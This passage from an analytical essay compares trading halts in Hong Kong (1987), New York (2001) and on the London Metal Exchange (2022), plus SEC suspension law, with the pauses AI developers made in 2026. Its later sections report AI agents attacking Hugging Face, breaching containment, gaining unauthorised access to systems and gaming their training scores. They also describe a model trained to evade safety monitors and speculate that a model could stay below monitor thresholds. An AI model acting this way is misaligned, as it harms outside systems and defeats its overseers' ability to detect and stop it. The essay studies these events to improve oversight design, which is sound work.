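The closure soon exposed a larger problem in index futures, which stopped trading too. Many people who had bought futures were defaulting on their losses. A guarantee corporation was supposed to pay the other side, but it had only HK$22.5 million in capital and reserves. Brokers estimated that covering a 1,000-point fall on some 40,000 contracts would take HK$2 billion, or HK$2 million a point. The index was about to fall by 1,120 points, of which the corporation could cover about 11 if the losing side paid nothing more.

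Much of the winning side consisted of foreign institutions that had sold futures and held shares worth HK$5–6 billion against them. Brokers warned that if the futures failed, these institutions would have to sell the shares, which were worth more than Monday's entire market turnover. The government turned down a first rescue plan and a proposal to settle every contract at Monday's price. It then hired a London merchant bank, and over the weekend the parties agreed on a HK$2 billion loan, half of it from public funds. The institutions promised not to dump their shares.

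This is the best argument for the closure, because a 15-minute halt would not have allowed time to negotiate such a rescue. But the closure also did harm. All but two of the companies running unit trusts (funds that investors can normally cash in) stopped paying investors out that week.

The market reopened at 11:00 a.m. on 26 October and lost a third of its value by the close. That evening the government and three banks had to arrange a second HK$2 billion, which nobody used. Some of the fall was overdue, since Hong Kong had not yet reacted to New York's crash. We can't tell how far prices would have fallen if the exchange had opened on Tuesday.

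The damage to the exchange's reputation is clearer. Li had denied that there would be any, according to the South China Morning Post, which notes that no other market closed. In December the exchange commissioned a survey of international investors, and all the respondents said the closure had hurt its standing. A British government file, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Hong Kong stock market and exchange rate* (1988), partly defends the closure on the grounds that other markets had stayed open but were also difficult to deal in. The Brady Report similarly says that trading may break down in a crash whether or not anyone halts it.

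The Davison Report kept the principle that market professionals should help write the rules. It recommended that paid, independent staff apply them, because members had conflicts of interest, and that outsiders sit on the exchange's governing body.

### A closure with no fall in prices

American stock exchanges did not open on 11 September 2001. The SEC said that day that the markets had made the decision themselves as a safety precaution, and that it strongly supported them. No index had fallen that morning, so a price threshold could not have stopped trading.

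Regulators, exchanges and Wall Street executives then planned the reopening together. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that telephone and power lines were down and that officials worried returning workers would get in the way of rescuers. Trading in US Treasury bonds resumed on Thursday for a shortened day. The group announced that share trading would restart by Monday 17 September, and that it would meet again the day after the announcement to see whether Friday was possible.

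Dick Grasso, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, said the test would be whether the whole industry was ready, rather than any one firm, according to Investment Executive. This mattered because the firms in the room had competing interests, and one with undamaged offices might have gained by reopening while its rivals still had no phones.

The exchanges and trading firms tested their systems on Saturday while the SEC watched. On Sunday the agency confirmed in its *Market Recovery Information* (2001) that the tests had succeeded and every stock market would open. On Monday morning the Federal Reserve held an emergency meeting and promised to keep supplying money. The SEC had also made it easier for companies to buy back their own shares. The Dow fell 684 points that day, a little over 7% (PBS, 2001), which was short of the 10% that would have triggered a circuit breaker at the time.

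The circumstances of the two closures differed too much to credit the gap between 7% and 33% to better management. Hong Kong reopened after a worldwide crash, with its futures market close to collapse. In New York, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt told CNN (2001), the problem was "a physical catastrophe" and not an economic one. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the exchanges and clearing organisations had largely escaped direct damage, and that the markets would probably not have reopened by that Monday otherwise.

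Deciding when to reopen a market is easier when the closure had a physical cause, because engineers can test whether the network works again. People who close a market because they fear panic have no comparable test. Hong Kong's committee chose to close the market for four days before anyone knew what would have to be repaired in that time.

### American time limits on discretionary stops

The exchanges closed voluntarily in 2001, but the SEC could have ordered them to close under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The section, whose current text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, provides for three kinds of order.

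| Order | Maximum length | President's role | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | 10 business days | None | No provision |
| Suspend all trading, on an exchange or elsewhere | 90 calendar days | Must tell the SEC that he does not disapprove before it takes effect; can end it later | No provision |
| Emergency order that changes or suspends rules or activities | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days if extended | Can end it | SEC must find that the emergency continues and that the order is still necessary |

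The SEC has wide discretion over when to stop trading, but the law sets the latest date on which the stop must end. The SEC can suspend trading if "in its opinion" the public interest and the protection of investors require it. Before stopping the whole market, it must consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the futures regulator, unless the emergency makes that impracticable. A court can review the order only on the information the SEC had at the time. It can block the order only after a hearing, and only if the order was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

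Until 1990 the President had to approve a market-wide suspension. Now he only has to say that he doesn't disapprove, but a suspension still can't take effect if he says nothing. *Delegation of Authority to Approve Suspension of Securities*, a government legal opinion on the older wording of the law, suggests that Congress may have involved him because the SEC is largely independent of the President and he would otherwise have no power to prevent it from closing the market.

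The attacks of 2001 led Congress to reconsider the limits on emergency orders. A bill described by the U.S. House of Representatives (2001) would have raised the limit from 10 business days to 30, and in some circumstances to 90 calendar days. The version enacted in 2004 allows at most 30 calendar days. The definition of an emergency had covered only extreme price swings and breakdowns in clearing and settlement, the process of completing trades. Congress widened it to include any major disturbance that substantially disrupts how the markets function, regardless of price movements.

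A maximum length does little to limit a stop if the people who imposed it can impose it again. In the 1970s, the SEC suspended trading in the shares of Canadian Javelin, a company it suspected of misleading investors, for ten days at a time and kept renewing the suspension for more than a year. After a short gap, it issued 37 more orders in a row, which kept trading suspended for another year. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, sued the agency.

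He won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978). The court held that the SEC could suspend trading for at most ten days over any one set of circumstances, even if it reconsidered the need every ten days. It called summary suspension an "awesome power" because the SEC can use it without notice or a hearing. If the SEC wanted a longer suspension, it could ask a judge for an injunction or start proceedings that included a hearing. It could also tell investors what it had found and let them decide for themselves.

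Even a short suspension can do lasting damage. In July 2026 two members of Congress asked the SEC to suspend trading for ten business days in any publicly traded Chinese company that the government adds to certain national-security lists. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warns that a temporary suspension can become "a practical death sentence for a stock". The proposal would make these suspensions nearly automatic and use a power meant to protect investors partly for foreign policy.

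### Nickel doubles before breakfast

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had automatic limits and managers with the power to stop trading, but in March 2022 neither worked in time. The account below comes mostly from the *Final Notice* (2025), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explained why it was fining the exchange.

| London time | Price of nickel per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
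| 7 March, 1:00 a.m. | $29,770 | Trading opens |
| 7:16 a.m. | $37,000 | Staff have already widened the limits |
| 6:59 p.m. | $50,300 | Trading closes |
| 8 March, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch the limits off |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Managers have just begun to discuss suspension |
| 7:30 a.m. | Just above $80,000 | Managers decide to suspend trading |
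| 8:15 a.m. | | Trading stops |

Many traders had sold nickel for delivery in three months, expecting the price to fall. As the price rose, the exchange's clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, made margin calls, demanding more and more money from these traders as security. Some of them bought nickel to close their positions, which pushed the price up further and led to larger calls. On the morning of 7 March the clearing house called for a record $5.1 billion, and several members paid late.

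Some members asked for a price limit or a circuit breaker. A committee with the power to intervene met at 4:00 that afternoon, at short notice and without a full briefing. It decided against a limit, partly because a limit might obstruct a genuine price move and partly because most of its members expected the price to come down. They also wanted more work done on the rules first. Instead, they capped prices on contracts for delivery within days, but the cap did not cover the three-month contract, whose price was rising sharply.

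Nobody passed on the managers' worries to the small team in Hong Kong that watched the market overnight. The exchange had price bands, similar to those of limit up–limit down, which rejected orders too far from recent prices. The team had learned to treat them as protection against typing errors and faulty algorithms. When the bands began to block real orders and traders complained, the team widened them, then turned them off at 4:49 a.m. They told London by email, which nobody there was reading at that hour.

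A board member woke at about 5:30, saw the price on his phone and proposed a suspension at 6:07. Trading stopped two hours and eight minutes later. At that morning's prices, members would have owed $19.7 billion at nine o'clock, and several would probably have defaulted. The managers then cancelled every trade made since midnight, worth $13.4 billion. They did not learn until about a day later that their own staff had switched off the bands.

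The cancellation is the most contentious part of the case because it took away profits that traders thought they had made, whereas a halt only prevents future trades. It also helped the members who could not have paid, and the clearing house that would have had to deal with their defaults. The hedge fund Elliott Associates and the trading firm Jane Street sued. Elliott said it had lost about $456 million in profit, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Court of Appeal dismisses challenge against London Metal Exchange nickel ruling*.

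The exchange won in the High Court in November 2023 and in the Court of Appeal in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, according to the London Metal Exchange. The appeal judges noted that the law required the exchange to be able to cancel trades after an extreme price movement, as City AM's *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024) reported. Linklaters explains that the judges accepted that Elliott's trades were a form of property, but the trades had been subject to the exchange's power to cancel them from the start. The rulings settle that the managers acted lawfully, but they don't show that a better-run exchange would have needed to cancel trades.

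The FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million for settling early, because the exchange had not trained its overnight staff to recognise a disorderly market or told them when to wake a manager. The exchange had also published nothing about one of its two kinds of price band. The FCA had never fined a British exchange before.

The LME replied that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder (Clifford Chance, 2025). The numbers partly support this reply. At their last setting, the bands let the price move by up to $6,000 an hour. If staff had left them as they were at 4:49, nickel could have reached only about $68,000 by 6:08, instead of $101,365. But it could still have reached $80,000 by 8:09, just before trading stopped. The bands would have prevented the spike and given managers more time, without necessarily changing the price they faced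 by then.

An independent review, which the LME commissioned and published in January 2023, found that one cause was the very large bets on a falling price that traders had built up in private deals, which the exchange could not see. The managers had suspected that traders were buying to escape their losses, but could not know how much more they would buy. The LME now collects weekly reports on such positions.

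Nickel trading resumed on 16 March with a 15% limit on daily price moves. Nine days earlier, the committee had declined to impose a limit. Trading during Asian hours did not resume for another year.

### Judgement or a rule?

People can recognise a reason to stop that no rule mentions, as they did in September 2001. They can also wait for repairs before restarting. An automatic rule that reopened the market after 15 minutes would have been useless while the telephones were down. Finally, people can let a justified fall continue. On 27 October 1997 the American circuit breaker closed a market that was still working, and someone with discretion might well have left it open.

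The nickel case shows how slowly people can decide to stop a market. On Monday 7 March, the exchange discussed stopping trading after a rise of 10%. The price had already passed that level by 1:34 that morning, almost 31 hours before the managers stopped the market. An earlier halt might not have solved much. Shanghai's exchange had a circuit breaker for nickel, which stopped trading after a 12% rise on the first day, and the price there rose another 15% on the second. One LME board member had worried that a suspension would only postpone a bigger move. But a halt on the Monday would at least have given the exchange a day to find out who was buying, before there were $13 billion of trades to cancel.

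Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because the people who know enough to decide quickly usually have something at stake. In Hong Kong, brokers decided whether they and other brokers would have to trade. In London, the managers' decision spared some customers at the expense of others. Those who lost out could suspect bad faith even if there was none, and three years of litigation followed the London decision. With a fixed 7% threshold, nobody decides on the day whether to stop trading, so nobody can be accused of favouring a friend then, although the people who choose the threshold may have interests too.

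Traders also have to guess how long a discretionary stop will last. The LME first suspended nickel for at least the rest of the day, then said it did not expect to reopen before 11 March, and reopened on the 16th. In the break-even calculation, a holder who cannot rule out a week's closure has a much higher lock-in cost than one who faces a 15-minute halt. On the other hand, an unannounced stop has no known trigger level, so traders cannot rush to trade before the price reaches it. Subrahmanyam saw the same advantage in a partly random trigger, but it may be lost once traders have been surprised the first time. After 1987, the Davison Report said Hong Kong had to assure the world that such a closure would not happen again.

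Section 12(k) reduces uncertainty about how long a stop will last by setting a deadline, but still leaves the decision to stop to people's judgement. It does less about delay or conflicts of interest, although the SEC is not itself a broker or an exchange. A deadline can also be harmful if the cause of the stop outlasts it. If the attacks of 2001 had destroyed a clearing house, reopening on a fixed date could have been worse than staying closed.

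These three cases probably make discretion look worse than it is. Stops become famous when they go wrong or when someone sues, and the 2001 closure is well known mainly because of the attack. The Securities and Futures Commission records that the Hong Kong exchange closed twice for ten days in 1967, during civil disturbances, and the LME had suspended nickel once before, in 1988, but few people remember these stops. The SEC's *Trading Suspensions* lists at least eleven suspensions of single stocks in 1996, hardly any of which probably attracted notice outside the companies concerned. Automatic halts have less of this problem because researchers can count every one, including those that had little effect.

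Decisions not to stop are even harder to count. If the nickel price had fallen overnight, as most of the committee expected, the decision not to impose a limit would have looked like good judgement, and the public might never have learned that the committee had met to consider one. The minutes of the 7 March meeting became public only because the FCA investigated. To compare judgement with rules fairly, researchers would need the minutes of such meetings from quiet weeks as well as from disasters.

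## Applying the evidence to stops for AI systems

AI developers stopped parts of their own work several times in 2026. Each company decided when to stop and what had to change before it restarted, so the stops were discretionary, more like the London nickel suspension than an automatic 7% halt. They are AI's closest equivalent to a record of trading halts, and they cover less than a year.

### How developers stopped work in 2026

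OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the largest stops after hundreds of AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face is a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) When OpenAI found out, it stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then reviewed each piece of work separately to decide whether it could resume. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

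In the same weeks, OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be able to find and exploit security flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Astra had taken no part in the attack, but OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when it had put new requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

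Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused outside organisations' security tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

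On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. To end the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses), according to the condition quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident, not from the later decision to stop everything else.

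| What stopped in 2026 | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments (April) | Faulty environments appeared faster than staff could check them | About a month | Repair, then a new certificate for each repaired environment |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
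| OpenAI: its largest training run | The attack, and early evidence about Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic: security tests of unreleased models | Unauthorised access during tests | Running again by 31 August | Real-time monitoring, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Unauthorised access during tests | Several weeks, longer for some | New monitoring; review by hand for some |
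| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Unauthorised internet access on 20 September | Until 1 October | Gap closed, further red-teaming |

Most of these details come from the companies, which chose what to publish, and a short, unannounced stop would not appear. Some of the stops were minor. In July, for instance, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its tests had missed.

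OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds, but crossing one does not trigger an automatic stop. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs adequate safeguards even while it is still in development. An internal advisory group recommends those safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee.

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's explanation concerned what happens when one developer pauses alone.

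In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did pause some tests and training that month, so the companies differed less than this suggests, but they still disagreed in public about whether to stop soon after having similar incidents. Two exchanges that share a 7% threshold can't have that disagreement on the day of a market fall, because they have already agreed when to halt trading.

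### A thirty-minute clock

The most mechanical part of these arrangements is a rule that OpenAI announced in August. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Limit up–limit down works similarly, pausing a stock at the edge of its price band unless traders resolve the situation within 15 seconds. Both rules make stopping the default when people are uncertain, whereas nickel kept trading on the London Metal Exchange amid uncertainty on the evening of 7 March 2022.

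OpenAI's rule still depends on a person acting, and the September incident showed how long that can take. An alert came about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. NDTV Profit reported that an automatic stop failed and staff ended the run by hand. The 30-minute rule may not have applied, because it covers only the most serious alerts, and Mediafax notes that OpenAI's monitoring had rated some similar cases as less serious than it should have.

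The delay was close to the two hours and eight minutes that passed between the first proposal to suspend nickel trading and the suspension. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, by contrast, halted its futures by hand within about a minute in March 2020, because a rule had already settled when to stop and staff only had to carry it out. Most of the time seems to be lost in deciding. An AI developer that keeps a person in the loop would therefore do well to decide in advance when the system should be stopped, so that the person only has to carry out the stop.

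### What the proposals borrow

In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, a post on a personal blog, Rosenfeld (2026) calls for simple mechanical breakers, unconnected to any network, that would trip automatically in an emergency and cut power to the internet and so to AI. These are electrical circuit breakers, the devices the market rule was named after, and the proposal borrows nothing from markets. But Rosenfeld shares one aim with the designers of the market rule, who also wanted to prevent officials and companies from making the decision during the emergency.

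An ordinary electrical breaker trips on excess current, but a dangerous model may draw no more power than a harmless one, so it is hard to say what the breaker should respond to. A false alarm would also do enormous harm. Cutting off the internet would stop payments and hospital systems, and engineers would lose their means of discussing how to restart. In September 2001, American exchanges stayed shut partly because the telephones were down.

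Legislators more often speak of a "kill switch". In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. These incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year.

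Like the market rule, the bill lists its triggers in advance, and the response it allows grows with the danger. That response ranges from limiting access to a full shutdown, much as the American halts range from 15 minutes to the rest of the day. But an official must first determine that an incident has happened and then choose a proportionate order, which the company carries out "as soon as practicable" in Anadolu Agency's paraphrase. The bill is therefore much closer in structure to section 12(k), under which the SEC suspends trading at its discretion, than to a circuit breaker.

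California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed a state version. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the state could order a developer to disable a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, and the order would stay in force while the developer appealed. The developer would be responsible for containing the problem first, and the state would step in only if the developer failed or refused. Developers would prepare shutdown procedures with cloud computing providers, and independent technical bodies would test them regularly. The procedures would cover both training and agents already in use. The plan would also shorten the deadline for reporting serious safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe.

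Regular testing is the part of the Californian plan that most resembles current market practice, since American exchanges and larger trading firms must test their halts every year. Keeping an order in force during an appeal is sensible if the danger is real, but it makes a mistaken order more harmful, and the people who issue the order will be under pressure to act on incomplete information. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that legislators want kill switches without having settled who may use one, what it turns off and when its use is justified. The market rule specifies all three in a few lines, largely because the index gives everyone the same signal.

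### A trigger that everyone can read

Everyone can measure a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close in the same way, but AI developers have no agreed numerical measure of danger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine policies set capability thresholds, but each took its own approach, and most, unlike those of xAI and Magic, did not rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

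OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August because it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level, according to a statement quoted on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at that level. Acting on doubt seems right when the possible harm is large, and here the doubt turned out to be justified. But reasonable people can disagree about how much doubt is enough to act on, whereas anyone can check whether an index has fallen 7%.

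A market's trigger also uses current prices, apart from a few stale ones. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were behind the attack of 11–13 July. A circuit breaker with that delay would have halted trading a week after the 1987 crash. Detection took longer in other cases. Mediafax reported that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services on 18 June, and that the company identified the incident on 11 August, 54 days later. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Anthropic has said that its checks before release did not reveal how badly its models might behave.

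Designers might do better to stop an AI system when a specific event occurs than when its danger reaches a certain level. Monitoring can check, for example, whether a system that should be offline has contacted an outside computer, and in September OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within about 15 minutes of such an event. The contact reveals little about how dangerous the system is, just as a 7% fall in the market reveals little about why prices fell. The Kill Switch Act's list shows the trade-off between other kinds of event. Deaths and financial losses can be counted, but only after the harm. Concealment would come earlier, but a system that is good at it would not set off the trigger.

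A fast trigger can also produce more false alarms than real ones, even when the detector is good. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 tasks a day, one of them dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones will produce about 100 false alarms a day and 0.9 real ones. If every alarm stopped the whole laboratory, the laboratory would never get any work done, and people would learn to ignore the alarms, much as Korea's 64 sidecars on the main market meant little to investors by December. A more careful check of each flagged task, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, would cut the false alarms to one a day and the real detections to 0.81. The second check takes time and misses a few real cases. OpenAI monitors in stages like this, and estimates that doing so adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

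Having people review automated warnings does not eliminate errors. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, and so left flawed environments in use too long.

### What a pause gives people time to do

Fifteen minutes can be enough for a market, because traders mainly need to see one another's orders. A faulty AI system will still be faulty when a fixed halt ends. OpenAI decided never to put the model from the September incident back into training, according to Mediafax. The longer stops of 2026 lasted from 11 days to about a month because engineers had to rebuild things, as they did in New York in September 2001, and nobody could have set the right length in advance.

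The laboratory experiments on markets do apply to AI systems in one respect. In Magnani and Munro's experiment, a halt helped when reliable news arrived during it and did harm when the news was poor. AI developers learned a good deal during their stops in 2026. While Anthropic's training environments were frozen in April, its staff flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown weaknesses. Both companies would probably have found some of these problems without stopping, but staff had more time to look, and nobody was adding new environments as fast as staff reviewed the old ones.

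Developers can also reverse training, which is much harder to do with market trades. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to game its scoring. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy. The London Metal Exchange did something similar when it cancelled a morning's nickel trades, but it then spent almost three years in court because someone stood to gain from every cancelled trade. Discarding training loses only computing time. It cannot undo what an agent has already done to other people's computers, so it is most useful for faults that staff catch early.

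An expiry date on a safety stop order would be useful, even though it cannot repair a fault, because whoever imposed the order would have to give reasons again by a known day to extend it. The SEC, for example, had to issue a new order every ten days to keep Canadian Javelin suspended for more than a year, and the Supreme Court later held that the law did not allow this. But if work restarts by default when an order lapses, a system whose fault has not been fixed goes back into service.

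### Auctions and tests

A reopening auction and a safety test both take place between a stop and a restart. The auction collects orders from many people who risk their own money, and it produces the price the market was missing. Trading can then resume without anyone having to judge whether that price is right. A safety test, by contrast, only gives evidence about whether the AI system is safe. That question has a right answer, but the people running the test may not find it.

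Showing that a system rarely fails takes many trials. If a system fails at random in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% or less when *n* is at least about 3/*p*. So 300 trials without a failure are enough to be fairly confident that the system fails less than once in 100 attempts. But if it carries out 10,000 tasks a day, it could still fail almost 100 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

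This assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is the weaker part of the argument. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The difference is large, but the testers already knew to look for this behaviour. A similar limit applies to the defences around a model. OpenAI strengthened them after the July incident and resumed work, and the September incident then exposed a gap. Kahn took this as a sign that the earlier repairs were insufficient.

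After some exchange-traded funds reopened badly in August 2015, the exchanges responded with extendable auctions. Staged testing of AI systems can work in the same way, with a failed test extending the stop. Developers have moved towards staged testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by its own employees, release to the public) and a safety review that is required before a model moves to the next. According to a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI has also made large-scale red-teaming part of its "safety cases", which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company uses them to decide whether training may go ahead.

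Traders know the reopening procedure before the halt, and none of them controls the result. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote the conditions for ending its September pause and judged for itself that it had met them. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reported in October that OpenAI had told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. Some conditions are also vague. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and will continue to do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". The company did not say what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

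### Who might rush before a stop

A laboratory that expects a stop soon could use the break-even calculation to decide whether to hurry a training run. This is conjecture by analogy with the magnet effect, since no data exist on whether anyone speeds up AI work because a stop is near.

Suppose a laboratory loses $2 million a day when idle, and rushing a run and skipping some checks costs $3 million in extra mistakes. A 72-hour stop would cost $6 million, so rushing pays if the chance of a stop is above 50%. A two-week stop would cost $28 million, so rushing pays if the chance is above about 11%. As in markets, a longer stop gives people more reason to act before it comes.

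The sums at stake in a real company are much larger. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. The article calls these commitments an incentive against any pause. The part that Anthropic cannot cancel averages about $113 million a day over ten years. Much of this computing would serve customers during a pause in training, so a training stop would waste only part of the money, but a tenth of it would be more than $11 million a day.

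Staff could also respond in ways that are harder to notice than rushing. An engineer who knows that a serious alert may stop a colleague's project for two weeks might grade the alert as minor. The engineer might mean no harm, and the same may be true of the staff who switched off the price bands for nickel.

Rival developers might hurry for a different reason. If governments agreed to stop all training above some level of capability, a company just below that level would gain by getting past it before the rule took effect. If only one company had to stop, its rivals could use the time to catch up. The second problem probably matters more at present, because no common threshold exists and the companies have publicly disagreed about pausing.

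An AI system might also adapt to the trigger. In Subrahmanyam's later model, a trader who sees a threshold coming can stay out of the market to avoid setting off a halt. An AI system that can recognise what its monitors look for could in principle stay just below the level that would stop it. Anthropic has already modified its new monitoring for training environments to avoid rewarding a model for evading it. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, and in simulations that model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. This shows that bad training can make a model willing to evade monitors, but not that any model has held back to avoid a stop.

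The choice of trigger affects how much of this could happen. A capability score rises over weeks, so people who can see it have time to plan around a threshold, whereas a containment breach has no visible lead-up. Unannounced inspections, which are hard to prepare for, resemble Subrahmanyam's idea of a partly random trigger.

### Stopping everywhere at once

When trading halts only in stocks, selling moves to futures. An AI system stopped in one place can likewise keep running elsewhere, including at sites the developer does not operate. Anthropic's three incidents all happened in an outside organisation's test environment, and Anthropic admits that its earlier security work had overlooked such tests.

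Copies of a model are harder still to stop. The Californian plan brings in cloud providers so that a developer can stop a model on rented computers, but according to the report behind the plan, as described by Al Bayan, it would be difficult to disable models already running on independent servers. An exchange does not have this problem, because its shares cannot trade on a private copy of the exchange.

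Stopping one AI developer also does less than stopping one exchange. When the main exchange halted a stock, European investors waited for its price, but AI developers have no similar reason to wait for a rival that has paused. Anthropic has said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way of pacing development across the industry. This is consistent with its reasons for giving up its own pledge, and it also suits a company that prefers not to pause alone. American exchanges adopted a common rule only after a crash, and they had one regulator over the stock exchanges and a futures exchange willing to cooperate. AI developers work in several countries and have no common regulator.

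### A laboratory run by several states

A laboratory that several states run together would avoid part of this problem, because one rule could cover all its sites. Suppose five states share an AI laboratory with sites in three of them. A council with one member from each state governs it, and decisions need three votes. The rule for a safety stop order has three parts:

- **Automatic stop.** If monitoring at any site records that a system has crossed its containment boundary, all three sites suspend training, testing and use of that system for 72 hours. Staff keep the saved copies and the records.
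- **Extension by vote.** The council can extend the stop by up to 14 days at a time, and must publish new reasons for each extension.
- **Restart after tests.** When no extension is in force, work resumes only once the system and its containment have passed a fixed set of tests. A team from outside the laboratory runs them.

This combined rule can be compared with two simpler ones. Under the mechanical rule, the laboratory stops for 72 hours and then restarts, whatever anyone has found. Under the discretionary rule, the council votes on whether to stop and later on whether to restart. The comparison uses invented figures. The council needs 10 hours to meet and vote, a real fault takes 12 days to repair, and the tests take 60 hours.

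| Case | Mechanical rule | Discretionary rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 72 hours lost | No time lost, if the council recognises the error | 72 hours lost |
| Real fault | Immediate stop, then restart on day 3 with the fault still there | 10 more hours of running, then a stop for as long as the council wants | Immediate stop, restart after about 14½ days |
| Deadlocked council | No effect on the stop or restart | No stop, or no restart if the deadlock comes later | Immediate stop; the tests alone determine the restart |

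The discretionary rule does best on the false alarm. Whether that advantage outweighs the 10-hour delay depends on how common false alarms are. If there were 20 false alarms for each real fault, the automatic rules would cause 60 idle days, which would cost $120 million at $2 million a day. That would be worth paying if letting a dangerous system run for 10 more hours could be expected to do more than $120 million of damage. Damage on that scale is plausible for a system that can break into well-protected computers, but not for an ordinary chatbot. The council could reduce the cost by letting four of its five members lift a stop early, but impatient members would then have a reason to lobby the others.

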